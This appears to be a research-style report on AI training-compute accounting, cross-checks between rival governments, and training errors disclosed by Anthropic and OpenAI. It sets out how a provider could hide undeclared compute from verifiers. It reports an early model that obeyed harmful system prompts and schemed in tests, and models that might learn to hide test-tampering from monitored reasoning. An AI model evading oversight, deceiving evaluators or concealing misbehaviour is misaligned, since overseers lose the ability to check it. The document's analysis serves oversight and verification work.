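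Under the general rule, the compute used for RL episodes also counts, since the model learns from them, although the Commission's examples do not mention them. The provider need not count the compute used to train the model that scores the episodes. It is less clear whether the compute used to run that model counts, because the list doesn't mention it, and over 100 million episodes it could be substantial.

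Distillation looks like the biggest gap. A company can train a very large model, use it to teach a smaller one, and leave the large model's training compute out of the smaller one's total, even though that compute contributed to the smaller model's ability. Erben and colleagues warn more generally that any definition of this kind gives developers a reason to design around it.

Readers cannot infer a developer's safety or testing effort from the EU figure. Two companies could each report 3 × 10^25 FLOP even if one had used another 3 × 10^24 on evaluations and red-teaming and the other had used none. Safety training does count, because it changes the parameters, but it is not reported separately from the rest of the total. Most of the compute OpenAI promised in 2023 would probably not count, since research compute is included only if it contributes to a model directly, and not through what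 people learn from the research. The Act has a separate requirement for testing, and the EU's Code of Practice covers the resources for it.

### Both methods on one run

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is old by the standards of the field, but Meta published unusually complete figures for it in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and in the accompanying model card, a fact sheet about the model. It is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The second method gives

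C ≈ 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The model card lists 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips. With the Commission's peak speed and its assumed utilisation, the first method gives

C = 30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 = 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Both results are well above the threshold, so the choice of method would not change Meta's duties. But the second result is 45% higher than the first. If the true figure is 3.8 × 10^25, a provider who reported 5.5 × 10^25 would be just outside the permitted margin, because the true figure is 31% below the reported one.

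The methods agree only if the chips averaged about 35% of their peak speed over all the hours on the model card. Meta's figures mostly explain this average. It reported a utilisation of 38–43%, depending on the number of chips and the length of the texts, and 41% in the main configuration of 16,384 chips. These figures describe the run while it was working. During one 54-day period, there were 466 interruptions, more than eight a day. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and faulty hardware caused most of those. Even so, Meta put its effective training time above 90%.

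| Utilisation in the first method | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 50%, as the Commission assumes | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| 41%, as Meta measured in its main configuration | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 37%, after taking off 10% for lost time | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| 35%, the value at which both methods agree | 3.8 × 10^25 |

A gap of about 7% remains in the third row, and it would be larger if Meta lost less than 10% of the time. The 54 days that Meta described may have gone better than the rest of the run. If all 16,384 chips had worked throughout, the GPU-hours would amount to about 78 days, so at least three weeks fall outside that period. The hours may also include some work other than pretraining.

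Alternatively, the second method's estimate may be slightly too low. Llama's layers are 16,384 numbers wide, and Meta used a context of about 8,000 tokens for most of the pretraining. At that length, the work that the shortcut omits adds roughly 4%. For the last part of pretraining, which involved about a twentieth of the tokens, Meta lengthened the context to about 131,000 tokens, and the omitted work is no longer small at that length. Counting all the omitted work could bring the total to around 4 × 10^25 and close most of the gap.

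### Utilisation with and without repeated work

Engineers use two definitions of utilisation, and a provider who picks the wrong one can overstate its compute by a third. During the forward pass, a model produces intermediate results that it needs again in the backward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later, which is called *recomputation*.

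*Model FLOP utilisation* counts only the operations that the training mathematically requires, while *hardware FLOP utilisation* counts every operation the chip performs, including repeated ones. If a developer recomputes the whole forward pass, each token takes eight operations per parameter instead of six. A hardware utilisation of 40% then corresponds to a model utilisation of 30%.

Recomputation need not count, so a provider using the first method should normally put model utilisation in the formula. A provider that takes *U* from the chips' activity counters could report four thirds of the required figure. The required figure would then be 25% below the reported one, which is within the margin of error but uses up most of it.

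None of this explains the difference for Llama. Meta reported model utilisation, and its engineers saved enough memory in other ways to train on 8,000-token sequences without recomputation.

### A run from 2026

Reflection's Beam, from 2026, is a more recent model with published figures for both tokens and GPU-hours. Its goodput of 77% and average utilisation of 18% multiply to an effective utilisation of about 14% over the whole run. Someone who knew only the GPU-hours and assumed 50% utilisation would estimate about 3.6 times the compute that ended up in the model, if they used the same peak speed as Reflection.

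Some of that difference depends on which work counts as training compute. A provider could argue that work erased by a crash need not count because it did not contribute to the model's capabilities. The Commission's list has no entry for such work. Counting it would change Beam's total little, since failures took up a modest part of the run, but it would matter much more for a company that abandoned a long stretch of training and went back to an earlier copy of the model.

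### How the Commission could check

The notification contains the provider's own estimate of the compute. Erben and colleagues warn that a regulator may receive a wrong estimate, or none at all if the company never declares the run.

Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report the results of both methods, so that the regulator can test a declared figure by looking for inconsistencies. Cloud companies, which rent out the chips, could also estimate the size of a run from their records. To find undeclared runs, a regulator could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks must, and keep a list of the world's large computing clusters. It could also look for models that perform too well for their declared compute, and protect employees who report violations. Erben and colleagues doubt that all this is feasible without new laws or international agreements,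 and they say it is unclear whether the Act gives the Commission access to cloud companies' data.

Reporting both figures would catch careless mistakes, but the two may not be independent, because engineers usually calculate utilisation from the number of tokens processed. If a provider puts that utilisation into the first formula, the two methods will agree except for differences caused by lost time.

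A dishonest provider could exploit this by understating the number of tokens it trained on. Suppose a company used as many H100-hours as Meta did, at a steady 43% utilisation with no lost time. Its true total would be 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, but it could declare 3.8 × 10^25 and claim a utilisation of 35%, and both figures would look plausible. This would hide about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost enough to train a model at the EU threshold. Confirming the hours with a cloud company would not expose the lie, because the provider would have reported them correctly.

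Looking for models that perform too well has a different weakness. An unusually good model may have had better data, or a large parent model whose compute the developer was entitled to leave out. A suspicious result is therefore a reason to ask the provider for an explanation.

Erben and colleagues would also have providers report when they commit the compute, when training ends and again when the model is final. These reports would help enforcement, and comparing the first two would show what share of the committed compute was delivered, although the 30% margin would hide any small shortfall.

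### What the Commission has asked for

The European Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission first used the new powers before the end of that month. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had demanded information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations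 and the monitoring of models after release, and the other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

Mondaq reports more than 30 companies in the second group. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that in October Virkkunen spoke of about 20, and of about ten developers of the most advanced models in the first group. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received questions, and said that the Commission had sent guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation.

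The European Commission did not ask a company to justify its compute figure in any of these accounts. It may have done so privately, since it prefers to start with informal technical talks with providers. Providers must keep up-to-date technical documentation that includes the computational resources they used. The Commission can formally demand this documentation and fine a company for incorrect or misleading answers.

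## Checking a training run's compute without trusting the developer

The European Commission starts from the developer's own compute figure and can fine a company that misleads it. Two rival governments that agreed to limit the size of training runs would need stronger checks, because each would suspect the other of undeclared runs. Researchers have proposed several ways for parties who do not trust each other to check compute.

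*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, compares the main proposals. It draws on 18 expert interviews but had not been through formal peer review. The paper calls the party under inspection the *Prover* and the inspecting party the *Verifier*. The Verifier has to establish that the Prover's declarations about its compute use are true and that there are no large undeclared uses, at known or hidden sites. For known sites, the paper proposes *compute accounting*. If the Prover can show what used nearly all of a site's capacity, too little is left for a secret training run.

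### From counting chips to checking workloads

The Verifier begins by counting the chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, by Yonadav Shavit, proposes that governments keep a directory of who owns every AI chip. Fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023, which makes such a directory more feasible. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, compare their serial numbers with the directory and look for signs of tampering.

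Shavit also calculates how many chips inspectors would have to check, assuming that each chip keeps occasional records of the model it is training. If an owner has 100,000 chips, they would have to make about 770 inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end. For a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, they would need only 60, because a bigger run has to use more chips or last longer. Catching the smaller run anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or some 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. That estimate assumes ten million chips worldwide, which is probably too low by now. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023.

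The Verifier calculates the site's capacity by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the time they were available. If it distrusts the manufacturer's figure for peak speed, it can compare the chips with known ones, or strip a few down layer by layer and scan them. Electricity meters on each server's power supply can show how many hours the chips were active.

The Prover then declares what the chips were doing. A full declaration contains the models, data, code and some intermediate results, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. The Prover would therefore first hand over only a *hash* of each file, a short string computed from the file that changes if the file changes and does not reveal its contents. This commits the Prover to one account before it knows which parts the Verifier will check.

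The Verifier then re-executes a random sample of the work. For training, it re-runs short stretches between two saved copies of the model. For a service to customers, it regenerates the answers to some of their prompts. This has to happen on a *trusted cluster*, a set of chips that the Verifier supplies and secures, in a building where the Prover controls everything that leaves. Ideally, only the word "pass" or "fail" leaves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

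Customers' data raises a privacy problem because the Prover must keep a prompt to reproduce its answer. Baker and colleagues estimate that the storage would add only about 0.01% or less to the cost of generating the answers, but some customers pay for a service that doesn't retain their data. The Prover could delete prompts after a few days, or large customers could store their own.

### What remains unexplained

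Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Over 90 days it could do at most

10^5 × 10^15 × 90 × 86,400 = 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

The Prover declares one training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and re-execution confirms it. The share of the site's capacity that the run took up depends on the run's utilisation.

| | At 35% utilisation | At 45% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
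| Capacity the run took up (FLOP) | 5.7 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^26 |
| Share of the site's capacity | 73% | 57% |
| Capacity left for other uses (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^26 |

Suppose the Prover reports a utilisation of 35% and proves that other work and idle time account for the remaining 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP of capacity. The declared figures then add up to the full capacity. But if the utilisation was really 45%, the run left another 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP of capacity free, equivalent to about 16,000 chips for the whole 90 days. At 45% utilisation, the Prover could have used that capacity for 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP of undeclared work, more than five times the EU's threshold of 10^25.

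In general, if *D* is the size of the declared run, the amount of work that could be hidden is

*D* × (true utilisation / reported utilisation − 1).

To keep hidden work below 10^25 FLOP in the example, the true utilisation could be at most 1.05 times the reported one, or 36.75% instead of 35%. The Verifier would have to know utilisation to within two percentage points, but Meta's own figures for Llama 3.1 varied by five. If the declared run were ten times larger, the same uncertainty would leave room for ten times as much hidden work.

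The Verifier could ignore the Prover's utilisation figure and assume that every site is well run, which is one of three accounting methods that Baker and colleagues describe. At an assumed 45%, the declared run explains only 4.4 × 10^26 of the site's capacity, so the Prover can't hide other computation by claiming low utilisation. But an honest Prover that managed only 35% can't explain 1.3 × 10^26, and so appears to be hiding something. Such a Prover is quite likely to exist, given how far Reflection's utilisation for Beam fell below the 40% that engineers aim for.

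Baker and colleagues suggest setting the assumed figure at what developers are known to achieve on similar work, and helping Provers who fall short to run their chips more efficiently. That would teach a rival to train models more cheaply, although they note that the possible gain is limited. They also suggest that the Verifier respond to a gap in stages, which could mean asking for an explanation, then taking larger samples at the suspect site, then having people read the Prover's code. In an extreme case, the Verifier could demand that the Prover switch the chips off during the investigation.

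Staff may be able to answer questions that the calculations leave open. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. A large secret run would probably need many people too, and any of them might report it or give it away in an interview. This protection will weaken if AI agents take over more of the engineering.

### Measuring the chips from outside

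The other two accounting methods use sensors attached to the chips. In one, the Verifier measures how much power each chip draws over time and multiplies the energy used by the number of operations the chip can do per unit of energy. But that number varies with the type of operation, how often the chip fetches data from memory, its clock speed and the weather. When Meta trained Llama 3, the training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

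Power readings also include recomputation. If the developer recomputed the whole forward pass, a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would look like 2.7 × 10^26. A Verifier who could not tell whether it had would be uncertain about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the uncertainty from utilisation in the example. An agreement could limit recomputation, but that would make training less efficient. The problem hardly arises when a model is only answering customers, because that involves no backward pass.

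The remaining approach is to check whether the pattern of a chip's activity over time fits the workload the Prover declared. This could support the assumption of a well-run site, because a new technique that raised utilisation might also change the pattern. But the Verifier has to know what pattern to expect, and predicting it for a given workload is still an open research problem.

Precise measurement may take one sensor per chip, and the industry buys millions of chips. A few meters could cover a whole data centre, but they would also measure the cooling and networking equipment, which adds error. Sensors reveal much less about a model than access to its code would. The Prover would worry more that a rival's device could spy on the site or sabotage it, so both sides would have to inspect a shared design and keep the sensors off the internet. Even then, Baker and colleagues expect such methods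 to work best where a small amount of undeclared computing would not matter much.

### Re-running parts of a training transcript

All of this accounting assumes that the declared run is genuine. To check that, Shavit would require the developer to keep a *training transcript*, a record of the settings, the random numbers used to start the run, the data in the order the model saw it, and copies of the model saved along the way.

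Shavit also wants evidence from the chips. A large model is split across many chips. At random moments, each chip's built-in software would pause the work and store a hash of that chip's piece of the model in the chip's memory. An inspector who later collects the hash can ask the Prover for the transcript of the run it came from. If the Prover has hidden the run, it has no honest transcript that matches the hash.

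To test a transcript, the Verifier picks two neighbouring saved copies, starts from the earlier one and repeats the training steps between them. If *W* is the later copy in the transcript and *W′* is the Verifier's result, the transcript passes when

‖*W* − *W′*‖ < ε,

which means that the distance between the two lists of numbers is smaller than an agreed tolerance, ε. This test comes from earlier work on *proof of learning*, which let developers prove that they had trained a model themselves.

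The compute needed for verification depends mostly on how many stretches the Verifier repeats. If the 2 × 10^26 run is divided into 10,000 stretches, the sampling formula given earlier shows that 29 checks have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects a tenth of them. Those checks take 0.3% of the run's compute, or about 19 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 such chips at 35% utilisation. Having the same chance of finding a fault that affects only 1% of the stretches takes 299 checks and about 200 days. In the meantime the developer has to keep 10,000 copies of the model. Shavit expects each copy to take up terabytes, so the total would be at least tens of thousands of terabytes. He thinks developers would accept a 1% overhead far more readily than a 20% one.

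Other researchers have forged proofs that passed the original test, and nobody has yet shown that any version of it is secure. In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed *proof-of-training-data*, which adds further checks. A model tends to do unusually well on data it was just trained on, so the Verifier can test whether each saved copy does so on the data that the transcript places immediately before it. The Verifier can also require the starting numbers and the order of the data to be verifiably random. Baker and colleagues consider these checks powerful, but note that experiments with them have been limited.

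Reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to check than ordinary pretraining, where the developer can commit to the data and its order before the run begins. In RL the model produces much of its own training data during the run, so neither the full dataset nor its order exists in advance. Shavit found no obvious way to extend advance commitments to RL, and randomising the data order doesn't work either. This is a serious gap for models with a long RL stage, such as Beam.

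### Why honest re-runs give different results

The test needs a tolerance because small rounding differences arise even when both parties start from the same copy and repeat the same steps.

A computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits a sum among many small tasks that may finish in a different order each time, so repeating the sum on the same chip can give a different result. Different types of chip also tend to group their sums differently. Because each training step builds on the one before, the models from two otherwise identical training runs slowly drift apart.

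The tolerance must be loose enough for the Verifier to accept honest transcripts but strict enough to reject false ones. Checking shorter stretches of training leaves less time for drift but requires more saved copies of the model. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, random differences between chips of the same kind were small compared with the signs of cheating. The experiments don't show how large the differences would be if the Prover and Verifier used chips from different manufacturers, as two rival countries might.

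Developers can remove some of the variation. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on its own chips, using infrastructure that gives the same result every time. On GPUs, fixing the order of additions tends to slow the computation.

The problem is easier when a model is only producing answers. Baker and colleagues give six reasons why repeated answers might differ, and think each has a fairly simple remedy. The Verifier can reuse the same random numbers and use whole-number arithmetic, where the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Some models also handle a prompt differently depending on which others arrive at the same time, so the Verifier has to rerun the whole batch. These remedies require the provider's cooperation, which an ordinary customer checking a paid model service doesn't have.

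### Receipts from the hardware

If chips counted their own operations, a verifier would have much less to estimate. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can read the data and instructions going in and out. Whenever the AI chip produces an intermediate result, such as an updated piece of the model, the second processor attaches a signed receipt for the computation behind it. The next chip to use the result adds its own work to the receipt and passes it on. At the end, the verifier can trace the receipts back to the random numbers at the start of training and add up the computation they record.

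Adding up the receipts can count the same work more than once. Suppose two chips start from a model that took 100 units of computing to train, each does 10 more, and they combine their results. Each receipt shows 110 units, which adds up to 220, but the true total is 120. The receipts therefore have to record where each unit of work came from. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the hardware designs in detail, including ways to retrofit existing chips.

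Receipts could protect secrets better than transcripts, because the processors can combine them into a single statement, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, and keep everything else private. Receipts could also support compute accounting for a whole site, by showing that the recorded work and confirmed idle time add up to the site's capacity. The Verifier would no longer have to guess the utilisation.

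Petrie and colleagues describe these mechanisms as rough sketches and are not certain that all of them would work in practice. One open problem is training data written by another model, because the compute used to generate it falls outside the run. The EU tells developers to count this compute when the data is private. A receipt system would miss that part of the total unless it traced the data back to the chips that produced it. Petrie and colleagues think the problem is probably solvable.

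The same hardware could also enforce compute limits by stopping any run that exceeded them. That would be more reliable than detecting a violation afterwards, but it would give whoever wrote the rules great power over other people's computers.

### What exists and what it exposes

The table summarises the situation in 2025 and draws mainly on Baker and colleagues. It includes *network taps*, devices that record the traffic between chips.

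| Method | State of development | What the Prover has to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes | Established in arms control and other regulation | Its sites and staff |
| Partial re-running of training | Limited experiments; no proven protocol | Models, data and code, inside a trusted cluster |
| Compute accounting with power sensors | Electricity meters exist; the analysis is only a proposal | Power readings and access to the servers |
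| Network taps | Proposal; nobody has solved the analysis | Traffic between chips, unencrypted or with the key |
| Signed records from the chips | Limited versions exist for single workloads; receipts for a large training run are a proposal | Possibly only the final statement |

Hardware for signed records is closest to existing products. Several chip designers offer *confidential computing*, which lets two parties run an agreed program without showing each other their data. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried it with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined for safety evaluations. But according to Petrie and colleagues, the GPU versions did not yet support jobs across several GPUs in April 2025, so they could not cover a large training run.

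The existing versions are also not secure enough to use against a hostile government. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in technologies of this type made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

Network taps, by contrast, could collect far more data than anyone could store. A single tap might fill a one-terabyte disk every few seconds, so it would have to keep only random samples. Researchers would then have to infer from those samples what program the whole cluster was running.

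Scher and Thiergart concluded in November 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They were more optimistic about one version of the tamper-proof processor, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips. They also favour a much simpler measure that needs no access to code, because the Verifier would check cables instead of workloads. Chips could sit in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to customers but not the large updates that chips share in a big training run.

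More generally, they argue that access can often replace technology. Inspectors who can enter a data centre, count the chips and question the staff don't have to wait for new hardware. Anthropic's September 2026 plan to have outside evaluators monitor its compute figures follows the same approach, though the evaluators will be there at the company's invitation.

### Checking a promise and checking a limit

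Most of this work is about limits, but Baker and colleagues also discuss rules that require a developer to do some computing. These rules are easier to check. If a company promises 20 million GPU-hours for alignment research, the Verifier only has to confirm that the declared work took place. It doesn't have to check what the other chips were doing or look for hidden data centres.

This applies only to promises of a fixed amount. To check a promised percentage, the Verifier also needs to know the total, which requires much of the full accounting. The Verifier would have to do all of that accounting to confirm a training pause like those of 2026, because the developer would be claiming that none of its chips did the forbidden work.

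A company that promises a number of GPU-hours can also get closer to its target by running its chips inefficiently. Work that takes 20 million GPU-hours at 35% utilisation would take only 15.6 million at 45%. A promise in FLOP avoids this problem if the Verifier counts only the operations that the declared work requires and re-runs a sample of that work.

Baker and colleagues cite Kahn's investigation of OpenAI as evidence that voluntary commitments can fail. Their methods could have shown how much compute OpenAI used on the projects it called alignment research, but not whether the projects were alignment research. Petrie and colleagues point out that hardware can check a claim automatically only if the claim can be stated in precise technical terms. "Research on aligning superintelligence" is not such a claim, so a person would still have to read the code and decide whether a project qualifies.

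## Safety training that departed from its plan at Anthropic and OpenAI

Re-running part of a training job cannot reveal a mistake in the program itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed such mistakes in training major models. In 2025 Anthropic left a set of safety examples out of Claude Opus 4's fine-tuning. In 2026 both companies disclosed that their *reward code*, the program or model that scores an RL episode, had read reasoning they meant to keep from it. In each case the GPU-hours, tokens and episode counts could have matched the plan almost exactly.

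### The dataset missing from Claude Opus 4

A *system prompt* is the set of instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts, for example to act as a travel agent. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, early versions of Opus 4 often complied with system prompts that asked for harmful behavior, even in extreme cases. In simulated tests, models told to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web ordered fentanyl and stolen identity information, and tried hard to find weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic called this willingness to comply the most concerning problem it found in testing the model.

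While investigating, Anthropic's staff discovered that they had "mistakenly omitted the only finetuning dataset that included harmful system prompts", so the delivered share of that dataset was zero. They restored it and made several other changes to the fine-tuning. When asked in one test to run a medical advice app that sold sham products, early versions of the model complied almost every time. The final model complied much less often, at the rate of earlier Claude models. Anthropic says the released Opus 4 very rarely obeys harmful system prompts, and usually only when someone has also written the start of its answers.

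Anthropic doesn't think the omission was the only cause, since fixing the problem took several kinds of intervention. It gives no figure for how much the dataset contributed. A before-and-after comparison can't isolate the dataset's effect, because Anthropic restored it along with making the other changes. To measure that effect, Anthropic would have had to fine-tune a version in which the restored dataset was the only difference.

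Staff found the omission by testing the model's behaviour, but a short script comparing the datasets in the plan with those the training program loaded might have found it sooner and with much less work. Counting the fine-tuning tokens would have been less reliable, because a small missing dataset barely changes the total. The behavioural tests worked because no other dataset covered harmful system prompts, so the gap showed up in one recognisable area. If Anthropic had lost one of ten overlapping datasets, the model might have behaved slightly worse in many situations, and staff might not have investigated.

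The problem also affected outside testing. Apollo Research, which Anthropic hired to test an early version of Opus 4, found that the model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against using it even inside the company. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts telling the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic had not yet fixed that version's excessive obedience to harmful system prompts, which it believes explains most, though not all, of Apollo's result. If so, Apollo had largely measured the effect of incomplete safety training. This resembles the Type III error of programme evaluation, although Apollo correctly described the version it received. Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the finished model, and relied on its own tests of similar situations to conclude that the model now behaved about as well as others on the market.

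Opus 4 was also pretrained on about 150,000 published transcripts that Anthropic would rather have kept out of the data. They came from experiments in which a fictional chicken company, Jones Foods, helped train the model. An early version of Opus 4 sometimes mentioned Jones Foods as if it were real. Anthropic largely removed this behaviour with extra training, but could no longer rely on tests related to those experiments for Opus 4. Checking a list of planned datasets might not have caught this error, because public transcripts can be mixed in with other web text. Anthropic now puts machine-readable markers in the transcripts it publishes so that developers can filter them out.

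### Why developers keep reasoning away from the score

Suppose that during RL, a model working on a programming task writes in its chain of thought that it will tamper with the tests instead of fixing the bug. If the reward code receives this reasoning and lowers the episode's score because of it, training might teach the model to stop cheating, or only to stop writing about it. Both changes raise the score if the cheating is hard to detect from the finished work. After many such episodes, the reasoning could look innocent while the cheating continued, and the developer would have lost a warning sign.

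Both companies meant their reward code to receive only the finished work, without the chain of thought, so that models would not be rewarded for misleading reasoning. In December 2025, Anthropic added a note to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card saying that the company had continued its "practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought" (Anthropic, 2025).

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses its model Claude Mythos Preview, discloses an exception to this practice. Some of the fine-tuning examples came from transcripts of earlier models, and Anthropic had selected these partly with filters that could read the reasoning. Models further back in this chain of models had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, so Mythos Preview may have inherited a little of that habit even without any error in its own training.

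Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's chain of thought gives a complete and accurate picture of how the model reasons, even when training hasn't rewarded or punished it. Anthropic relies on a weaker claim, that if the chain of thought doesn't mention a subject, the model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it. Rewarding or punishing the chain of thought could undermine that claim too.

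Here the company specified a limit of zero exposed episodes, so the natural equivalent of the share delivered is the fraction of episodes that were not exposed.

### What the companies disclosed

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes, contrary to its rule. If the model was trained on as many episodes as Reflection's Beam, the error affected at least eight million of them. It occurred in three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science, engineering and mathematics problems. In some cases the reward code included *preference models*, which score an answer by predicting how much people would like it. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview.

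Before using a training *environment* (a task together with its tools and reward code), Anthropic examines it for ways to cheat and for mismatches between the instructions and the scoring. It found and fixed numerous faults this way. The company has not measured how well the process works and knows that it missed some bad environments. The process was also designed for faults other than passing too much text to the scorer, which can happen even when the task is sound and the scoring rules are sensible.

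*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the non-profit AI safety group Redwood Research, describes two other cases at Anthropic in which a model's chain of thought (CoT) was exposed to scoring. A separate, earlier error affected Opus 4.6 in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this. This casts doubt on the word "continued" in the December 2025 note.

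The error behind the 8% also affected later models. A commenter on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, citing Anthropic's system cards, says it affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 and a much smaller share for Opus 4.8.

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that the models grading episodes had access to the reasoning in part of the RL training of recent OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI had shown Redwood Research a draft, and Redwood responded with *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. Redwood was not sure whether this was a share of all RL training or only of what OpenAI called the "portion of training which had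 CoT grading", in which case the overall share would be lower. It cautiously assumed that the figure covered all RL training.

Redwood's critique of Anthropic had praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding this mistake. Redwood had heard that OpenAI's staff worked hard to prevent it, and OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to write about their intention to misbehave. The example was o3, an older model, so the observation may have been right about that model. But the episode shows that even well-connected outsiders can infer little about a training process from the behaviour of the resulting models.

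### Three ways to find an exposure

The simplest method is to print the exact input to the reward code for a random sample of episodes and look for reasoning text. Redwood Research thinks that reading 100 such inputs would probably have exposed the error behind the 8%, if the checker had known that reasoning should not be there. Without knowing that, even a careful checker could read a faulty input and agree with the score.

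A checker can also replace the chain of thought in a finished episode with different text, leave everything else unchanged, and score the episode again. If the reward code is an ordinary program that always gives the same output for the same input, any change in the score proves that the reasoning reached it. This test is easy to automate, so it can cover far more episodes than a person could read.

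A language model used as a scorer may give different marks to identical text. If those marks have a standard deviation of one point on a ten-point scale, the difference between two marks has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. It then takes about 800 pairs of marks for an average shift of 0.1 points to be twice its standard error, and about 80,000 pairs for a shift of 0.01 points. Even a fairly large test could therefore miss a weak influence on the score.

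The test should also include replacement reasoning that a grader would be likely to penalize, such as an admission of cheating. A grader might react only to such an admission and ignore ordinary reasoning. In that case, swapping one harmless chain of thought for another would not change the score, and the test would wrongly suggest that the chain of thought has no effect on grading.

Reading the inputs can reveal an exposure even if it has no effect on the score, because the reasoning appears in the text. Changing the reasoning reveals only exposures that affect the score, but it gives some idea of how strong the effect is. A developer needs to read the inputs to find out whether it broke its own rule, while changing the reasoning is more useful for estimating the harm.

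OpenAI built an automated system that detects training on chains of thought, and found its exposures by running the system on past training runs. Such a scan can in principle examine every episode rather than a sample, but it depends on adequate records and on recognising reasoning in whatever form it reaches the grader. Redwood Research hopes the system will also prevent new cases.

### How large a sample would have been enough

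The sampling formula given earlier shows that some of the disclosed errors were much harder to detect than others. The table assumes that the checker picks episodes at random from the whole run and recognises the fault on sight.

| Error | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 checks find it | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
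| Earlier error in Opus 4.6 | 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

The true share for the earlier Opus 4.6 error was below 0.01%, so even 30,000 checks would have given less than a 95% chance of finding it. At one minute each, those checks would take a person 500 hours. No company is likely to ask for that on every model, but a program could search that many inputs.

If the checker recognised only one in ten of the exposed episodes, the chance of finding the Mythos Preview error in 100 checks would fall from 99.98% to 55%.

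All episodes in an environment normally use the same reward code, so faults cluster by environment. This clustering doesn't make a random sample from the whole run less effective, but it may weaken a convenience sample. Suppose that 8% of environments are faulty, all environments supply equally many episodes, and a checker reads 20 episodes from each of five randomly chosen environments. The checker reads 100 episodes but has only five independent chances to find a fault, so the probability of finding one is 1 − 0.92^5, or 34%.

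When faults cluster in particular environments, a checker can often find them with fewer checks by sampling from every environment. Suppose a run has 1,000 environments, and the only faulty one supplies 0.01% of the episodes. A random sample would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of including one from that environment. Reading one episode from every environment takes 1,000 checks and is certain to include an affected episode, provided the fault affects every episode in its environment. If the fault appears only when, say, the reasoning exceeds a certain length, one episode per environment is not enough to guarantee finding it.

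Faults can also cluster in time, as the earlier Opus 4.6 error did. If all the exposed episodes had fallen in the last 1% of the run, they would have made up as much as 1% of that part. At that rate, 299 checks there would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one. Redwood Research suggests concentrating some checks on particularly influential parts of training, such as the end.

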